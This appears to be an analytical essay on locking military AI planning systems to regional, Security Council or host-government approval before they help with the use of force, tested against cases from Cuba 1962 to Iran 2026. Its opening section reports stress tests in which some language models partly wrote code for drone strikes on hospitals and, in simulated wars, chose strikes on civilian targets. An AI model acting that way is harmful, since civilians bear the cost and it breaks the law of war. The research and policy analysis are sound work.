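Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models 322 requests that plainly violated the laws of war. They based the requests on the 161 customary rules identified by the International Committee of the Red Cross. One request asked whether guards could flog prisoners as a deterrent. Three other language models judged each response by majority vote.

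Refusal rates ranged from 88.8% for Mistral Large, which failed to refuse about 36 of the requests, to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A commander also needs the reason for a refusal to know which condition is missing. The models differed much more in how often they refused and gave a reason, from 7.8% of requests for o3-mini to 80.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A short instruction citing humanitarian and human rights law raised the rate of refusals with a reason from 24.5% to 98.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 32.3% for o3-mini.

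The requests were deliberately blunt. One was for a drone program that would find hospitals and launch missiles at them. Some models objected but still supplied part of the code.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested models in simulated wars of fourteen turns. On average, Llama 3.1 chose 3.47 strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation, GPT-4o chose 1.50 and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90, though the margins of error were wide. The study found no significant difference between world regions. In Mavi and colleagues' study, GPT-4o had refused 98.8% of the requests. The two tests are too different for a precise comparison, but a model that refuses an openly illegal request may still choose an illegal act while pursuing a military goal.

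AI systems have had mixed results in tests of legal writing. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, an international law contest for students, and the briefs received average to superior scores. Judges praised the briefs' organization but found the legal analysis weaker. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Their draft judgments at first looked valid even to the jury, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. Because the exam covers Polish law, this result shows only that a bad legal text can look convincing.

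Mavi and colleagues' study and the war simulations cover conduct during a war, but none of these tests covers whether a state may go to war. Conduct falls under a separate body of law, which binds both sides however the war began. A model could refuse every request to torture prisoners and still help plan an invasion that spared civilians but had no legal basis.

A better test for this purpose would use real regional decisions with small changes. If researchers replaced "welcomes" with "authorizes" in Resolution 2337, the model's answer about the use of force should change. If they told the model that it was working for Senegal instead of The Gambia, its answer should stay the same. This test would reveal some bias towards the user without relying on the model's account of its own reasoning. It should also give the model credit for answering "unclear" when lawyers would.

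### Who should settle doubtful readings?

The deploying state's lawyers should not decide what an ECOWAS decision means, because the restraint exists to check the state they represent. The developer has less stake in the war, but it has no authority to interpret the decision and may depend on the same government for contracts.

The body that made the decision is the natural first choice to clarify it. It knows what it meant and could answer a specific question within hours. But its members might later broaden an approval to protect a government that had already exceeded it. A clarification should therefore apply only to future actions and require the same majority as the original decision.

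*Treaty-Following AI* prefers a court or arbitral body created by the treaty. The body could rule on hypothetical cases before a crisis, such as whether a "deployment of troops" includes air strikes, and AI agents could apply those rulings later. The article acknowledges that such a body might drift from what governments agreed, and that adding one to an existing treaty could be difficult.

Governments can also stop an interpreting body they dislike from working. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members. To prevent this, a regional panel would need judges with fixed terms, and substitutes chosen in advance. In urgent cases, three judges from states not taking part in the operation could have 24 hours to answer. If they missed the deadline, the AI system would refuse to help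 start the operation.

Organizations could avoid many of these disputes by answering the eight questions in the decision itself. The Benin statement would have needed only a few more lines to record the vote, name the mutineers, specify whether aircraft could strike them and set an end date. Answering them is harder when members disagree. Resolution 2337 passed unanimously in part because its drafters had removed the wording on force that Russia opposed, and demanding a clear answer might have lost Barrow the Council's support.

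## Where no regional organization can decide

An AI system can check and interpret a regional decision only if some organization can make one. On a strict reading of the treaties, fewer than a third of UN members belong to an organization that claims the power to use force against its own members.

The third column of this table covers the use of force against a member without its government's current consent, because an organization needs no special power to help a government that asks.

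| Organization | Members | Can it approve force against a member? | Voting rule | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | 55 | Yes, for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity | Two-thirds of the Assembly | Power never used; other missions with consent |
| ECOWAS | 12 | Yes, on broad grounds including coups | Two-thirds of those present in a nine-member council | Liberia, Sierra Leone, The Gambia, Benin |
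| Southern African Development Community (SADC) | 16 | Yes, but only with Security Council authorization | Consensus | Lesotho 1998, Congo 2023 |
| Arab League | 22 | Only to repel aggression | Unanimity without the aggressor; later amendments of uncertain status | Lebanon from 1976; endorsed the Yemen war |
| Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) | 6 | No | Unanimity of those voting | Bahrain 2011, by request |
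| OAS | 34 | Not under its charter alone | Two-thirds in 1965 | Dominican Republic 1965 |
| Rio Treaty | 18 on the latest voting list | Yes, but it cannot make a member send troops | Two-thirds, without the states in dispute | Cuba 1962 |
| NATO | 32 | No | Consensus | Kosovo and Libya, both non-members |
| European Union | 27 | No | Unanimity | Missions abroad, such as Macedonia 2003 |
| CSTO | 6, though Armenia froze its participation in 2024 | No | Consensus | Kazakhstan 2022, by request |
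| Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | 11 | No | Consensus | None |
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) | 10 | No | Consensus | None |
| South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC) | 8 | No | Unanimity | None |
| Pacific Islands Forum | 18 | Doubtful | Consensus | Solomon Islands 2003, by request |

### Counting the states covered

The number of UN members covered depends on what counts as a power to use force:

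- **54 of 193 (28%)** belong to the African Union, which can intervene over atrocities inside a member state. Its 55th member, the Sahrawi Republic, is not in the UN. ECOWAS and SADC add nobody, because all their members are in the African Union too.
- **65 (34%)** are covered if the count includes the Arab League's power to repel one member's aggression against another.
- **83 (43%)** are covered if it also includes the Rio Treaty.
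- **About 120 (62%)** are covered on the broadest view, which follows Graham (2005), in *Regionalisation and Responses to Armed Conflict*. He credits the whole OAS, the Pacific Islands Forum and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, with a power of internal enforcement.

Graham's coding is generous, because the Pacific declaration he cites refers to "targeted measures" without mentioning troops, and the OAS Charter leaves military action to separate treaties such as the Rio Treaty.

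Even the lowest figure includes a power that has not yet been used in practice. De Wet found that SADC's interventions rested on the recognized government's consent.

### Gaps in Asia, overlaps in Africa

SAARC's charter requires unanimity and excludes "bilateral and contentious issues", a category that covers nearly everything India and Pakistan might fight about. Its leaders have not held a summit since 2014. Northeast Asia has no comparable organization. China, Japan and the two Koreas never settled their disputes well enough to create one, and Japan and South Korea rely on separate alliances with the United States. China, India and Pakistan all belong to the SCO, but it decides by consensus and has no power to use force against a member.

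In Africa, several organizations can claim authority over the same conflict. The Democratic Republic of Congo belongs to the African Union, SADC, the East African Community and a Central African organization. An East African force deployed there in 2022, but the Congolese government grew dissatisfied and declined to extend its stay. SADC troops took over in December 2023. A government may choose who helps it on its own territory, but a neighbour planning an invasion could also look for whichever organization would approve it. The African Union's rules give it primary responsibility for peace on the continent, so a designer could reasonably rank it first, though this would make decisions somewhat slower.

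Graham suggests that the UN Secretary-General could set criteria for which organizations count as regional and help define "security regions". This would resolve some of the overlaps but do little to fill the gaps, since placing India and Pakistan in the same region does not create a body that both would obey.

### Why the leading AI states are the least exposed

None of the 54 states in the strict count is a leading developer of AI. China belongs to no organization that has the power to use force against it. The United States can block any NATO decision. It also belongs to the OAS and the Rio Treaty, but it has the means to ignore an OAS decision.

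African governments accepted outside intervention because of the genocide in Rwanda, while rich and well-armed states had less reason to accept it. AI itself does not explain this difference, but the rich and well-armed states are also the ones that can afford to train the most capable models.

This pattern affects which countries end up with AI systems that stay locked until a regional organization authorizes force. A company in California could sell Nigeria a planning system that waits for ECOWAS's approval, and Nigeria might have few other suppliers. The same company would struggle to impose a similar condition on the Pentagon, which dropped Anthropic over much narrower limits.

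### Caracas, January 2026

On 3 January 2026 US forces attacked Venezuela and captured President Nicolás Maduro. UN Secretary-General Guterres (2026) described US forces operating across Caracas and in three northern states. Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) records an emergency Council meeting on 5 January, but no proposed resolution or statement in the following month.

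The regional organizations did little more:

- **The Caribbean Community (CARICOM)** issued a statement on the day of the raid. CARICOM (2026) affirmed sovereignty and called for dialogue without criticizing the United States. One of its members, Trinidad and Tobago, signalled support for Washington at the OAS, as the journalist Polo reported.
- **The Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC)** met by video on 4 January. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina leads bloc to stop CELAC rebuke of US action in Venezuela* (2026), Argentina and nine other governments blocked a joint condemnation.
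- **The OAS** held a special meeting on 6 January. O Povo's *Reunião da OEA sobre Venezuela expõe divisão política no continente* (2026) reports no negotiations, document or decision.
- **The European Union** could not get all 27 members behind a mild statement on respect for the UN Charter. Hungary is missing from the 26 supporters named in the EEAS's *Statement by the High Representative on the aftermath of the U.S. intervention* (2026).

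American pressure inside the OAS cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States does not belong to CELAC. Latin American governments disagreed about the raid. The *Statement from Spain, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, and Uruguay* (La Moncloa, 2026) rejected it, while Argentina, Ecuador, Paraguay and El Salvador defended it at the OAS. Some governments may also have feared retaliation.

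Venezuela had no representative at the OAS. Maduro's government announced in 2017 that the country would leave, and the organization later seated a representative of the opposition leader Juan Guaidó. After the opposition weakened, the OAS recognized no successor, though it still lists Venezuela as a member.

Suppose the US military had planned the raid with an AI system whose limits depended on OAS decisions. Under a permission rule or a condition rule, the system would have refused, because the OAS had approved nothing. Refusing would have been legally correct, since the raid had no Security Council authorization and Venezuela's government had not consented, but the refusal would not have reflected any judgment by the region. A system designed to help unless the OAS objected would have helped, because the OAS never objected.

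The system would also have had to recognize the raid as a use of force. The American delegate told the OAS that the United States "did not invade Venezuela" and had carried out a "targeted law enforcement action", as quoted in the Caribbean Times' *VENEZUELA-OAS prepared to play a meaningful role in Venezuela’s future*. A lock that applied only to operations its users called war would not have blocked the raid. The lock should apply whenever armed forces act on another state's territory without that state's consent, whatever their government calls the operation.

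A promise to follow domestic law would not have been enough either. According to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, the administration relied on a 1989 Justice Department memorandum concluding that the Constitution does not require the president to comply with the UN Charter. Press reports that US forces used Claude in the operation do not establish what Claude did or how much it mattered.

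### The Rio Treaty returns

On 20 November 2026, parties to the Rio Treaty voted 14 to 2, with one abstention, to consult on organized crime and terrorism. The United States was among the sponsors. El Observador's *Uruguay y Brasil votaron en contra de activar el TIAR* reports that Brazil and Uruguay voted against, the Bahamas abstained, and Venezuela has no recorded vote. Foreign ministers must meet within 75 days, by 3 February 2027.

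The resolution treats drug trafficking and terrorism as a possible danger to peace under Article 6 of the treaty, but it expressly limits the ministers to measures that do not involve armed force. El Mostrador's *Secretismo de Estado* (2026) reports that Chile's ambassador stressed this limit during the debate. An AI system that processed only the "danger to peace" language could wrongly treat the resolution as approval of strikes on drug gangs.

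The limit applies to this meeting, and a later one could lift it. El Espectador's *¿Qué es el TIAR, el pacto de defensa que Colombia apoya activar* explains that the treaty allows armed force if its consultation body approves. This resolution got 14 votes from the 18 states on the voting list, two more than a two-thirds majority. Many of those governments might refuse to back force, but a permission rule tied to the treaty would rely on that refusal to prevent it. Mexico, which left the treaty in 2002, told the OAS that designating a gang as terrorist under one country's law does not authorize military operations in another, according to Infobae's *México rechaza en la OEA el término “narcoterrorismo”* (2026).

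Membership and governments' positions both change with elections. Chile, Colombia and Honduras opposed the Caracas raid in January, but by November all three had changed presidents and sponsored the new resolution. Uruguay decided to leave the treaty in 2019 and announced its return the next year under a new government, according to la diaria's *Uruguay y Brasil rechazaron en la OEA la convocatoria al TIAR* (2026).

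The OAS found it easier to act on a small state. In August it voted 26 to 1, with Mexico abstaining, to convene foreign ministers over Nicaragua's cancelled elections, according to ABC Color's *La OEA reunirá a sus cancilleres para actuar ante la suspensión* (2026). Nicaragua had left the organization in 2023. The two cases are not directly comparable, because holding a diplomatic meeting is a much smaller step than condemning an invasion, but the OAS did not manage to call even such a meeting over Caracas.

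### Iran, from February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, two days after a round of nuclear talks in Geneva. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Center for International Policy argues that they were illegal because the Security Council had not authorized them and Iran was not attacking either country at the time. Australia's prime minister supported them as a way to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. That justification depends on a very loose definition of an imminent attack.

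No regional organization had authority over all the states involved. Iran, Israel and the United States do not belong to the Arab League or the GCC, so neither organization could have authorized or forbidden the campaign. An AI system could have read the two organizations' statements only as the views of exposed neighbours.

Individual Gulf governments had a more practical power, because they host American bases. Under the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, a state that lets another use its territory to commit aggression commits aggression itself. A Gulf state's AI system should therefore treat a request to support strikes from those bases as a use of force. If Iran fired at the bases, the host could defend itself, and under the GCC's defence pact the attack would count as an attack on all members, but neither would make the original strikes lawful.

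Iran belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), with China, Russia and India. After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the SCO issued a statement condemning the strikes, but India said it had taken no part in the discussions. An AI system tied to the SCO would have had to decide whether a statement that one member disowned counted as a decision.

The evidence of AI use is somewhat better for Iran than for Caracas. Shany writes in *In Claude We Trust?* that the US military was widely reported to have used Claude to select targets. He also mentions speculation that AI contributed to a strike on a school by relying on outdated maps, but stresses that no hard evidence supports it. Nothing in these reports suggests that the system assessed whether the war was legal.

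### The same rule in different regions

Suppose three governments ask identical AI systems to help stop a massacre in a neighbouring country, and each system needs approval from a regional organization. Kenya could ask the African Union to approve an operation in another African state. Poland could ask NATO, even if the target were outside the alliance, as Yugoslavia was in 1999. India would have no regional organization that could approve the operation. The approval requirement could let the first two systems help but would always block the third, even though the facts are the same.

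Letting the system help wherever no regional organization exists would be worse. Iran would then have had less protection than Burundi simply because no organization like the African Union could refuse on its behalf.

The default also affects whether governments stay in these organizations. If an AI system refuses to help use force against states outside every regional organization, military rulers have another reason to leave theirs, as the Sahel juntas left ECOWAS. If the system helps by default, leaving becomes dangerous. That might keep some governments in, but it would expose those that never had an organization to join.

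Strong states gain under most versions of the rule. They can often choose which organization to ask, influence its vote, or run a system without the lock. A small state that bought its AI abroad would have fewer ways to avoid the limit. The rule could still protect small states from one another, which would have some value in Africa, but it would not limit all states equally.

### Refusing by default

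When no regional organization can decide, the system should refuse by default, but it should drop the regional requirement if the Security Council has authorized force or a government in control of its country has asked for help. Without these exceptions, the system would block lawful operations. In 1999, for example, Australia led a force into East Timor with Security Council authorization and Indonesia's consent, but without a vote by any regional organization.

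With those exceptions and one for self-defence, a default refusal blocks only operations that the Charter already prohibits. It would have correctly blocked the operations in Caracas and Iran, as long as the system did not accept an unsupported claim of self-defence.

The harm falls on people facing mass murder in a region without an organization. India's intervention in East Pakistan in 1971 and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in 1978 both helped end atrocities. India had a claim to self-defence after Pakistan bombed its airfields, and Vietnam cited Cambodian attacks across the border. A cautious AI system might have rejected both claims, at least as grounds for marching on Dhaka or Phnom Penh.

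### Asking the General Assembly

A 1950 resolution called "Uniting for Peace" lets the General Assembly meet in emergency session when a veto blocks the Security Council. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call the session. States from every region vote in the Assembly.

The Assembly has voted against great powers before. Security Council Report gives the result on the US invasion of Panama as 75 votes to 20, with 40 abstentions. But a state has to raise the matter, and none did in the first month after Caracas. The system should therefore require a vote in favour and never treat the absence of a vote as permission.

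The UN General Assembly would not have approved the interventions in the hard cases either. In December 1971 it voted 104 to 11 for a ceasefire and withdrawal in the India–Pakistan war, and in 1979 it voted 91 to 21 for foreign forces to leave Cambodia. Most governments gave more weight to the ban on invasion than to the mass killings that the invasions ended.

The Assembly's resolutions on force are only recommendations, so its approval could replace a missing regional vote, but it could not provide the legal basis that a condition rule also requires.

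### A standing panel, or another region

States could instead appoint a panel of jurists in advance and give it a few days to answer. Such a panel can be independent. An inquiry commissioned by the European Union into the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia found that Georgia's initial attack was unjustified and that much of Russia's response went beyond lawful defence. But the inquiry began after the war had ended and took about ten months to report. A faster panel would depend heavily on what the governments involved chose to show it, and it could not make an illegal war legal. Its answer would be most useful as evidence on narrow questions, such as whether an armed attack had taken place.

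Another possibility is to ask an organization from a different region, which might have less at stake. But a government could keep asking organizations until one agreed. Suppose five organizations each have a 20% chance of approving an act of aggression and decide independently. The chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the designer assigns one organization in advance, or draws one by lot, the chance stays at 20%.

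Choosing a distant organization also has drawbacks. The African Union would know less than Iran's neighbours about Iran's nuclear programme, and its members would have little reason to risk their political influence over the decision. Many of them also depend on American or Chinese money, so drawing lots would give the attacker less control over who judges its case, but wouldn't make every judge independent.

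## Which rule would have worked across the cases

The table covers seventeen uses or threats of force. It assumes that the intervening state planned each one with an AI system tied to the organization it would most naturally have asked. International courts have barely addressed these cases, so the second column gives the more convincing legal view.

| Case | Lawful? | Permission rule | Condition rule | Evidence rule |
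|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba 1962 | Probably not | Help after the OAS vote | Refuse | Probably refuse |
| Dominican Republic 1965 | No | Help after eight days | Refuse | Help with a rescue only |
| Czechoslovakia 1968 | No | Refuse, unless a joint statement counts | Refuse | Refuse |
| Grenada 1983 | Probably not | Help if tied to the OECS | Refuse, on public documents | Help with a rescue at most |
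| Liberia 1990 | Doubtful | Help | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Sierra Leone 1998 | Probably | Probably help | Help if recognition is enough | Probably help |
| Kosovo 1999 | No | Help | Refuse | Refuse |
| Iraq 2003 | No | Refuse | Refuse | Probably refuse |
| Libya 2011, first strikes | Yes | Depends on the organization | Help | Help |
| Yemen 2015 | Probably, at first | Help after three days | Same, if recognition is enough | Help in part |
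| Burundi 2015–16, forced entry | No | Refuse, if it read the decision correctly | Refuse | Probably refuse |
| The Gambia 2017 | Probably | Help, a month too early | Help if recognition is enough | Probably help |
| Kazakhstan 2022 | Yes | Help | Help | Help, but not with the crackdown |
| Niger 2023, threatened invasion | Doubtful | Help | Doubtful | Probably refuse |
| Benin 2025, air strikes | Yes | Refuse, if the jets flew first | Refuse | Help |
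| Venezuela 2026 | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Iran 2026 | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

### Judged by the Charter alone

*Jus ad Bellum's Regulatory Form* lists three generally accepted grounds for force: consent, Security Council authorization and self-defence. Nine of the seventeen operations lacked, or probably lacked, all three. Under the permission rule, the system would have helped with four of the nine (Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Grenada and Kosovo), and it could have helped with Burundi too if it had misread a communiqué. It would also have refused to help with Benin. It would have correctly refused to help with the attacks on Iraq, Venezuela and Iran, but only because no organization had approved them.

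Under the condition rule, the system would have helped with none of the nine. Its one clear mistake is Benin.

The evidence rule makes no clear mistakes, which should make a designer suspicious. Its answers come from weighing the same facts and arguments as those in the "Lawful?" column, with hindsight and without a government choosing what the system sees. They show what a well-informed neutral lawyer would have done, whereas a real system in March 2003 would have been reading American and British claims about Iraqi weapons.

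### Judged by the Charter and the protection of civilians

Some readers will also want to judge operations by whether they were likely to save or kill many people, even when that conflicts with the legal verdict. By that standard, Kosovo counts against the condition and evidence rules, at least for those who consider the operation "illegal but legitimate". Yemen counts against all three rules, because each would have allowed the system to help with at least part of the war.

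The permission rule doesn't outperform the alternatives by this standard either. It gets Kosovo right but still makes its other errors. It also wouldn't have helped the victims of the worst killings, since no regional organization approved India's intervention in East Pakistan or Vietnam's in Cambodia.

### A combined rule

Suppose the system helps only if three things are true:

- A regional organization approved the operation before force began.
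- The approval stands without the votes of interested members, meaning those that send troops or lend bases.
- The Security Council has authorized the operation, or the target's government has validly consented.

To test this, assume that every organization publishes its votes, which would be a large change for most of them. The seventeen cases then sort as follows:

- **Correctly refused:** Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Czechoslovakia, Grenada, Kosovo, Iraq, Burundi, Venezuela and Iran.
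- **Correctly helped:** The Gambia, once the Security Council had backed Barrow, and the first strikes in Libya, if the Council's authorization settles the disagreement between the Arab League and the African Union.
- **Refused although lawful or probably lawful:** Benin, Kazakhstan and Yemen.
- **Still doubtful:** Liberia and Niger, where the president's consent was weak, and Sierra Leone, where it is unclear whether ECOWAS had approved the march on the capital.

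Excluding interested members from the vote would have been a problem in Kazakhstan's case, because all five of its CSTO allies sent troops and only Kazakhstan itself would have been left to vote. In Benin's case the problem is timing, because the jets probably flew before ECOWAS acted.

One change fixes both. When a government in control of its country publicly asks for help, the system could assist there for fourteen days without a vote. After that, the uninvolved members would have to confirm the operation. The fourteen-day limit is based only on the CSTO's stay in Kazakhstan, which lasted about that long. Security Council authorization should also replace the vote, as it would in regions without an organization.

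The request has to come from the host government itself. In August 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Colombia, Guatemala and Honduras had agreed to joint military operations on their soil. AP's *After boat strikes, US military expands campaign on land in Latin America* (2026) reports that Guatemala denied agreeing to this. A system that treated the Pentagon's announcement as proof of Guatemala's consent would have been wrong.

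The rule would still have blocked the system in Yemen at the start, because Hadi had lost his capital and the coalition bombed before the League voted. That is probably an error under a strict reading of the law. Twelve League members other than Yemen were outside the coalition, though, and their ministers could have voted in the two days between Hadi's letter and the first strike. If they had agreed, the system could have helped defend Aden. If they had refused or stalled, Aden might have fallen, but the war that followed might also have been much smaller.

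The intervention in Kosovo would also remain blocked. A designer who cares most about stopping massacres could add an exception for them, but the system would then be designed to violate the UN Charter, and the designer would have to trust whoever certifies the massacre.

### When waiting for a vote could be fatal

A missile from a neighbouring country can land within minutes, and no council of ministers meets that fast. The defender may also have lost its links to the outside world. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous military system may have to act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. A self-defence exception therefore has to work from the system's own sensors, with no signed message from abroad. That is also when the deploying state has the most control over what the system believes, so the exception has to be narrow:

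- The attack has started. Weapons are in the air or troops have crossed the border. An attack that the government merely expects doesn't count.
- The system may help stop the attack on the state's own territory, waters and airspace. Across the border, it may help hit only the weapons that are firing.
- Ships and bases abroad may defend themselves, but the system won't plan retaliation for them.
- An ally may help if the victim asks, and at first only on the victim's territory.
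- After 48 hours, any strikes across a border need confirmation of the attack from several uninvolved governments, and the state must have sent the Security Council the report that Article 51 requires.

The limit on ships comes from the Gulf of Tonkin incident. On 4 August 1964, American destroyers reported an attack by North Vietnamese boats that historians now think never happened. The United States bombed bases on the mainland the next day. Under these limits, the system could have helped the destroyers fire at what they thought were boats, but it could not have helped plan the air strikes.

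Ukraine would have lost little under this rule in 2022. Its AI system could have defended the country from the first hour, and governments that were already condemning the invasion would quickly have given the confirmation needed for strikes on Russian airfields.

The rule would disadvantage a state that sees an attack coming and wants to strike first, as Israel did in June 1967, because it would have to plan that strike without the system. Some lawyers will find this too strict, but governments have already interpreted "imminent" very broadly, and a machine can check whether a missile is in the air much more easily than it can predict whether one will be launched soon.

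Governments can stretch "attack" as well. At a meeting of defence leaders in October 2026, Pentagon adviser Eric Geressy called drug cartels "the al-Qaida and ISIS of the Western Hemisphere", according to The Ritz Herald's *Western Hemisphere Defense Leaders Advance Joint Campaign Plan Against Cartels*. Article 6 of the Rio Treaty, as quoted in Búsqueda's *Uruguay cuestiona “asimilar delincuencia con terrorismo”*, covers aggression that is not an armed attack and any other situation that might endanger peace in the Americas. Those are grounds for a meeting, but a shipment of cocaine should not qualify for the self-defence exception.

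### What the vote adds

If the system already needs Security Council authorization or consent, also requiring a regional vote can seem unnecessary. The cases partly support this objection. The system would have made all nine correct refusals without the regional vote requirement, because nobody with the power to do so had authorized those operations or validly consented to them.

The vote matters when someone has to judge whether consent to an intervention is real, as in Liberia, Sierra Leone, Yemen, The Gambia and Niger. Without it, the intervening state's lawyers would decide whether a captive or exiled president could still invite its troops. O'Keefe and colleagues include having multiple independent veto points among the tools for preventing unlawful government action in advance, and a vote by uninvolved neighbours would add another veto point.

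Some governments in the region claim only this limited role for regional votes. When the OAS debated the Rio Treaty in November 2026, Mexico's ambassador said that using force in another state requires the Security Council's authorization, Infobae reports. Uruguay's ambassador said the treaty is an exception to the region's ban on force and must be read very narrowly, according to la diaria. So the objection rules out a large role for regional votes, but they would still be useful in about five of the seventeen cases.

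### Blocs made to order

A government that needs a regional vote could found an organization that will vote in its favor. Something close to this is happening in the Americas, though for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2026 the United States launched the Americas Counter Cartel Coalition, also called the Shield of the Americas. Mexico News Daily's *Why isn't Mexico part of Trump's new 'Shield of the Americas'?* reports that President Trump described the heart of the agreement as a commitment to "using lethal military force" against cartels. He also called Mexico, which is not a member, the epicentre of cartel violence. Hegseth heads the coalition, according to the US Department of War's *Hegseth Touts Americas Counter Cartel Coalition During Panama Visit*. By late October its members were working on a governance charter, which would make it look more like a regional organization.

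If a permission rule accepted approval from any regional body, an AI system following it could soon have approval for strikes in Mexico. Under the combined rule, the system would refuse however many members voted yes, because Mexico has not consented and the Security Council has not authorized force. A treaty setting up the restraint should also name the accepted organizations and let parties add others only after a delay of several years.

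A list does not stop a bloc from taking over an organization already on it. Infobae's *Estos son los compromisos conjuntos que asumirá Colombia tras su adhesión formal* (2026) reports that fifteen governments in the Shield of the Americas announced in September that they would ask the OAS to activate the Rio Treaty. Twelve of them sponsored the November resolution, and twelve votes are just enough for a two-thirds majority. The group, which formed in March, could therefore carry a vote under the 1947 treaty if it held together.

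The resolution's sponsors may not stay united on the use of force. Búsqueda reports that two of them, Colombia and Peru, stressed after the vote that the resolution does not include armed measures. Still, the fact that blocs can be made to order is a decisive objection to the permission rule. It is a problem for the combined rule mainly where consent is disputed, because a captured organization could vouch for a puppet president.

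### Pressure on the voters

Governments already buy votes on war and punish countries that vote against them. In 1990, Yemen voted against the Security Council resolution that authorized force against Iraq, and the United States cut off most of its aid to Yemen. If a vote at ECOWAS or the African Union also unlocked military software, the bribes, threats and spying would get worse.

The combined rule makes buying a yes vote less useful, since the system still needs authorization or consent, but it makes buying a no vote more useful. If an operation needs approval from two-thirds of the uninvolved members, a hostile power can block a legitimate rescue by winning over slightly more than a third of them.

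A secret ballot could protect small states from retaliation. The organization could exclude members with a stake in the dispute and let the others sign with a threshold signature that hides who took part. But then voters at home could not hold their government accountable for its vote, and outsiders could not see that a government had sold it. This problem has no good solution. Designers can lower the stakes by using regional votes only when a state's consent is disputed, but those votes would probably still face pressure.

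### Why a state would accept the lock

A general will ask why his army should use software that can refuse when a neighboring army's software can't. Geressy reflected the current mood in Washington when he told the October meeting that his department "will never tie a commander's hands" for the benefit of criminals who exploit the law.

Political scientists also say that a state "ties its hands" when it makes a promise believable by arranging things so that it would harm itself by breaking it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this idea to a United States that might one day have AI powerful enough to overwhelm its rivals. Those rivals could attack first out of fear, so the United States would have a selfish reason to show that it wouldn't use such AI to threaten their survival. One measure the paper considers is writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications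 of US models.

Promises alone won't reassure rivals. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from looking peaceful until it is ready, so it will make the same gestures even if they require sacrifices. Intentions also change with governments. Patell and Guest think the rivals would have to believe both that the known systems will refuse and that no secret ones exist, and the tools for checking either claim are immature. A superpower probably can't fully reassure its rivals, but a rival that is already unsure may need only a little more confidence to hold back from war.

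The problem should be easier between ordinary neighbours, who have less to gain from an attack and cannot hope to escape its consequences. They could adopt the restraint together through a treaty that takes effect only once all the named rivals have ratified it, and that lets each party suspend its lock if another removes its own. *Treaty-Following AI* presents this kind of reciprocal commitment as a main attraction of its design. It also warns that a government might route a forbidden task through another department's agents, so the treaty would have to cover every government system able to plan an operation. The treaty could also use Patell and Guest's idea of holding assets in escrow. Each state would deposit money and forfeit it if inspectors found a lock missing. The deposit might be large enough to matter to a small state, though it never would to a superpower.

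Some states would stay out, as happened with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally credited with keeping down the number of nuclear states, yet India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and North Korea left. The draft calls for stronger commitments because a single breakout to superintelligence could be a catastrophe. A treaty on AI and war can work with more holdouts. If Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire both have the lock, each is a little safer from the other whatever Russia does. A state whose main fear is a great power without the lock gets much less from signing, so the objection still holds for that state.
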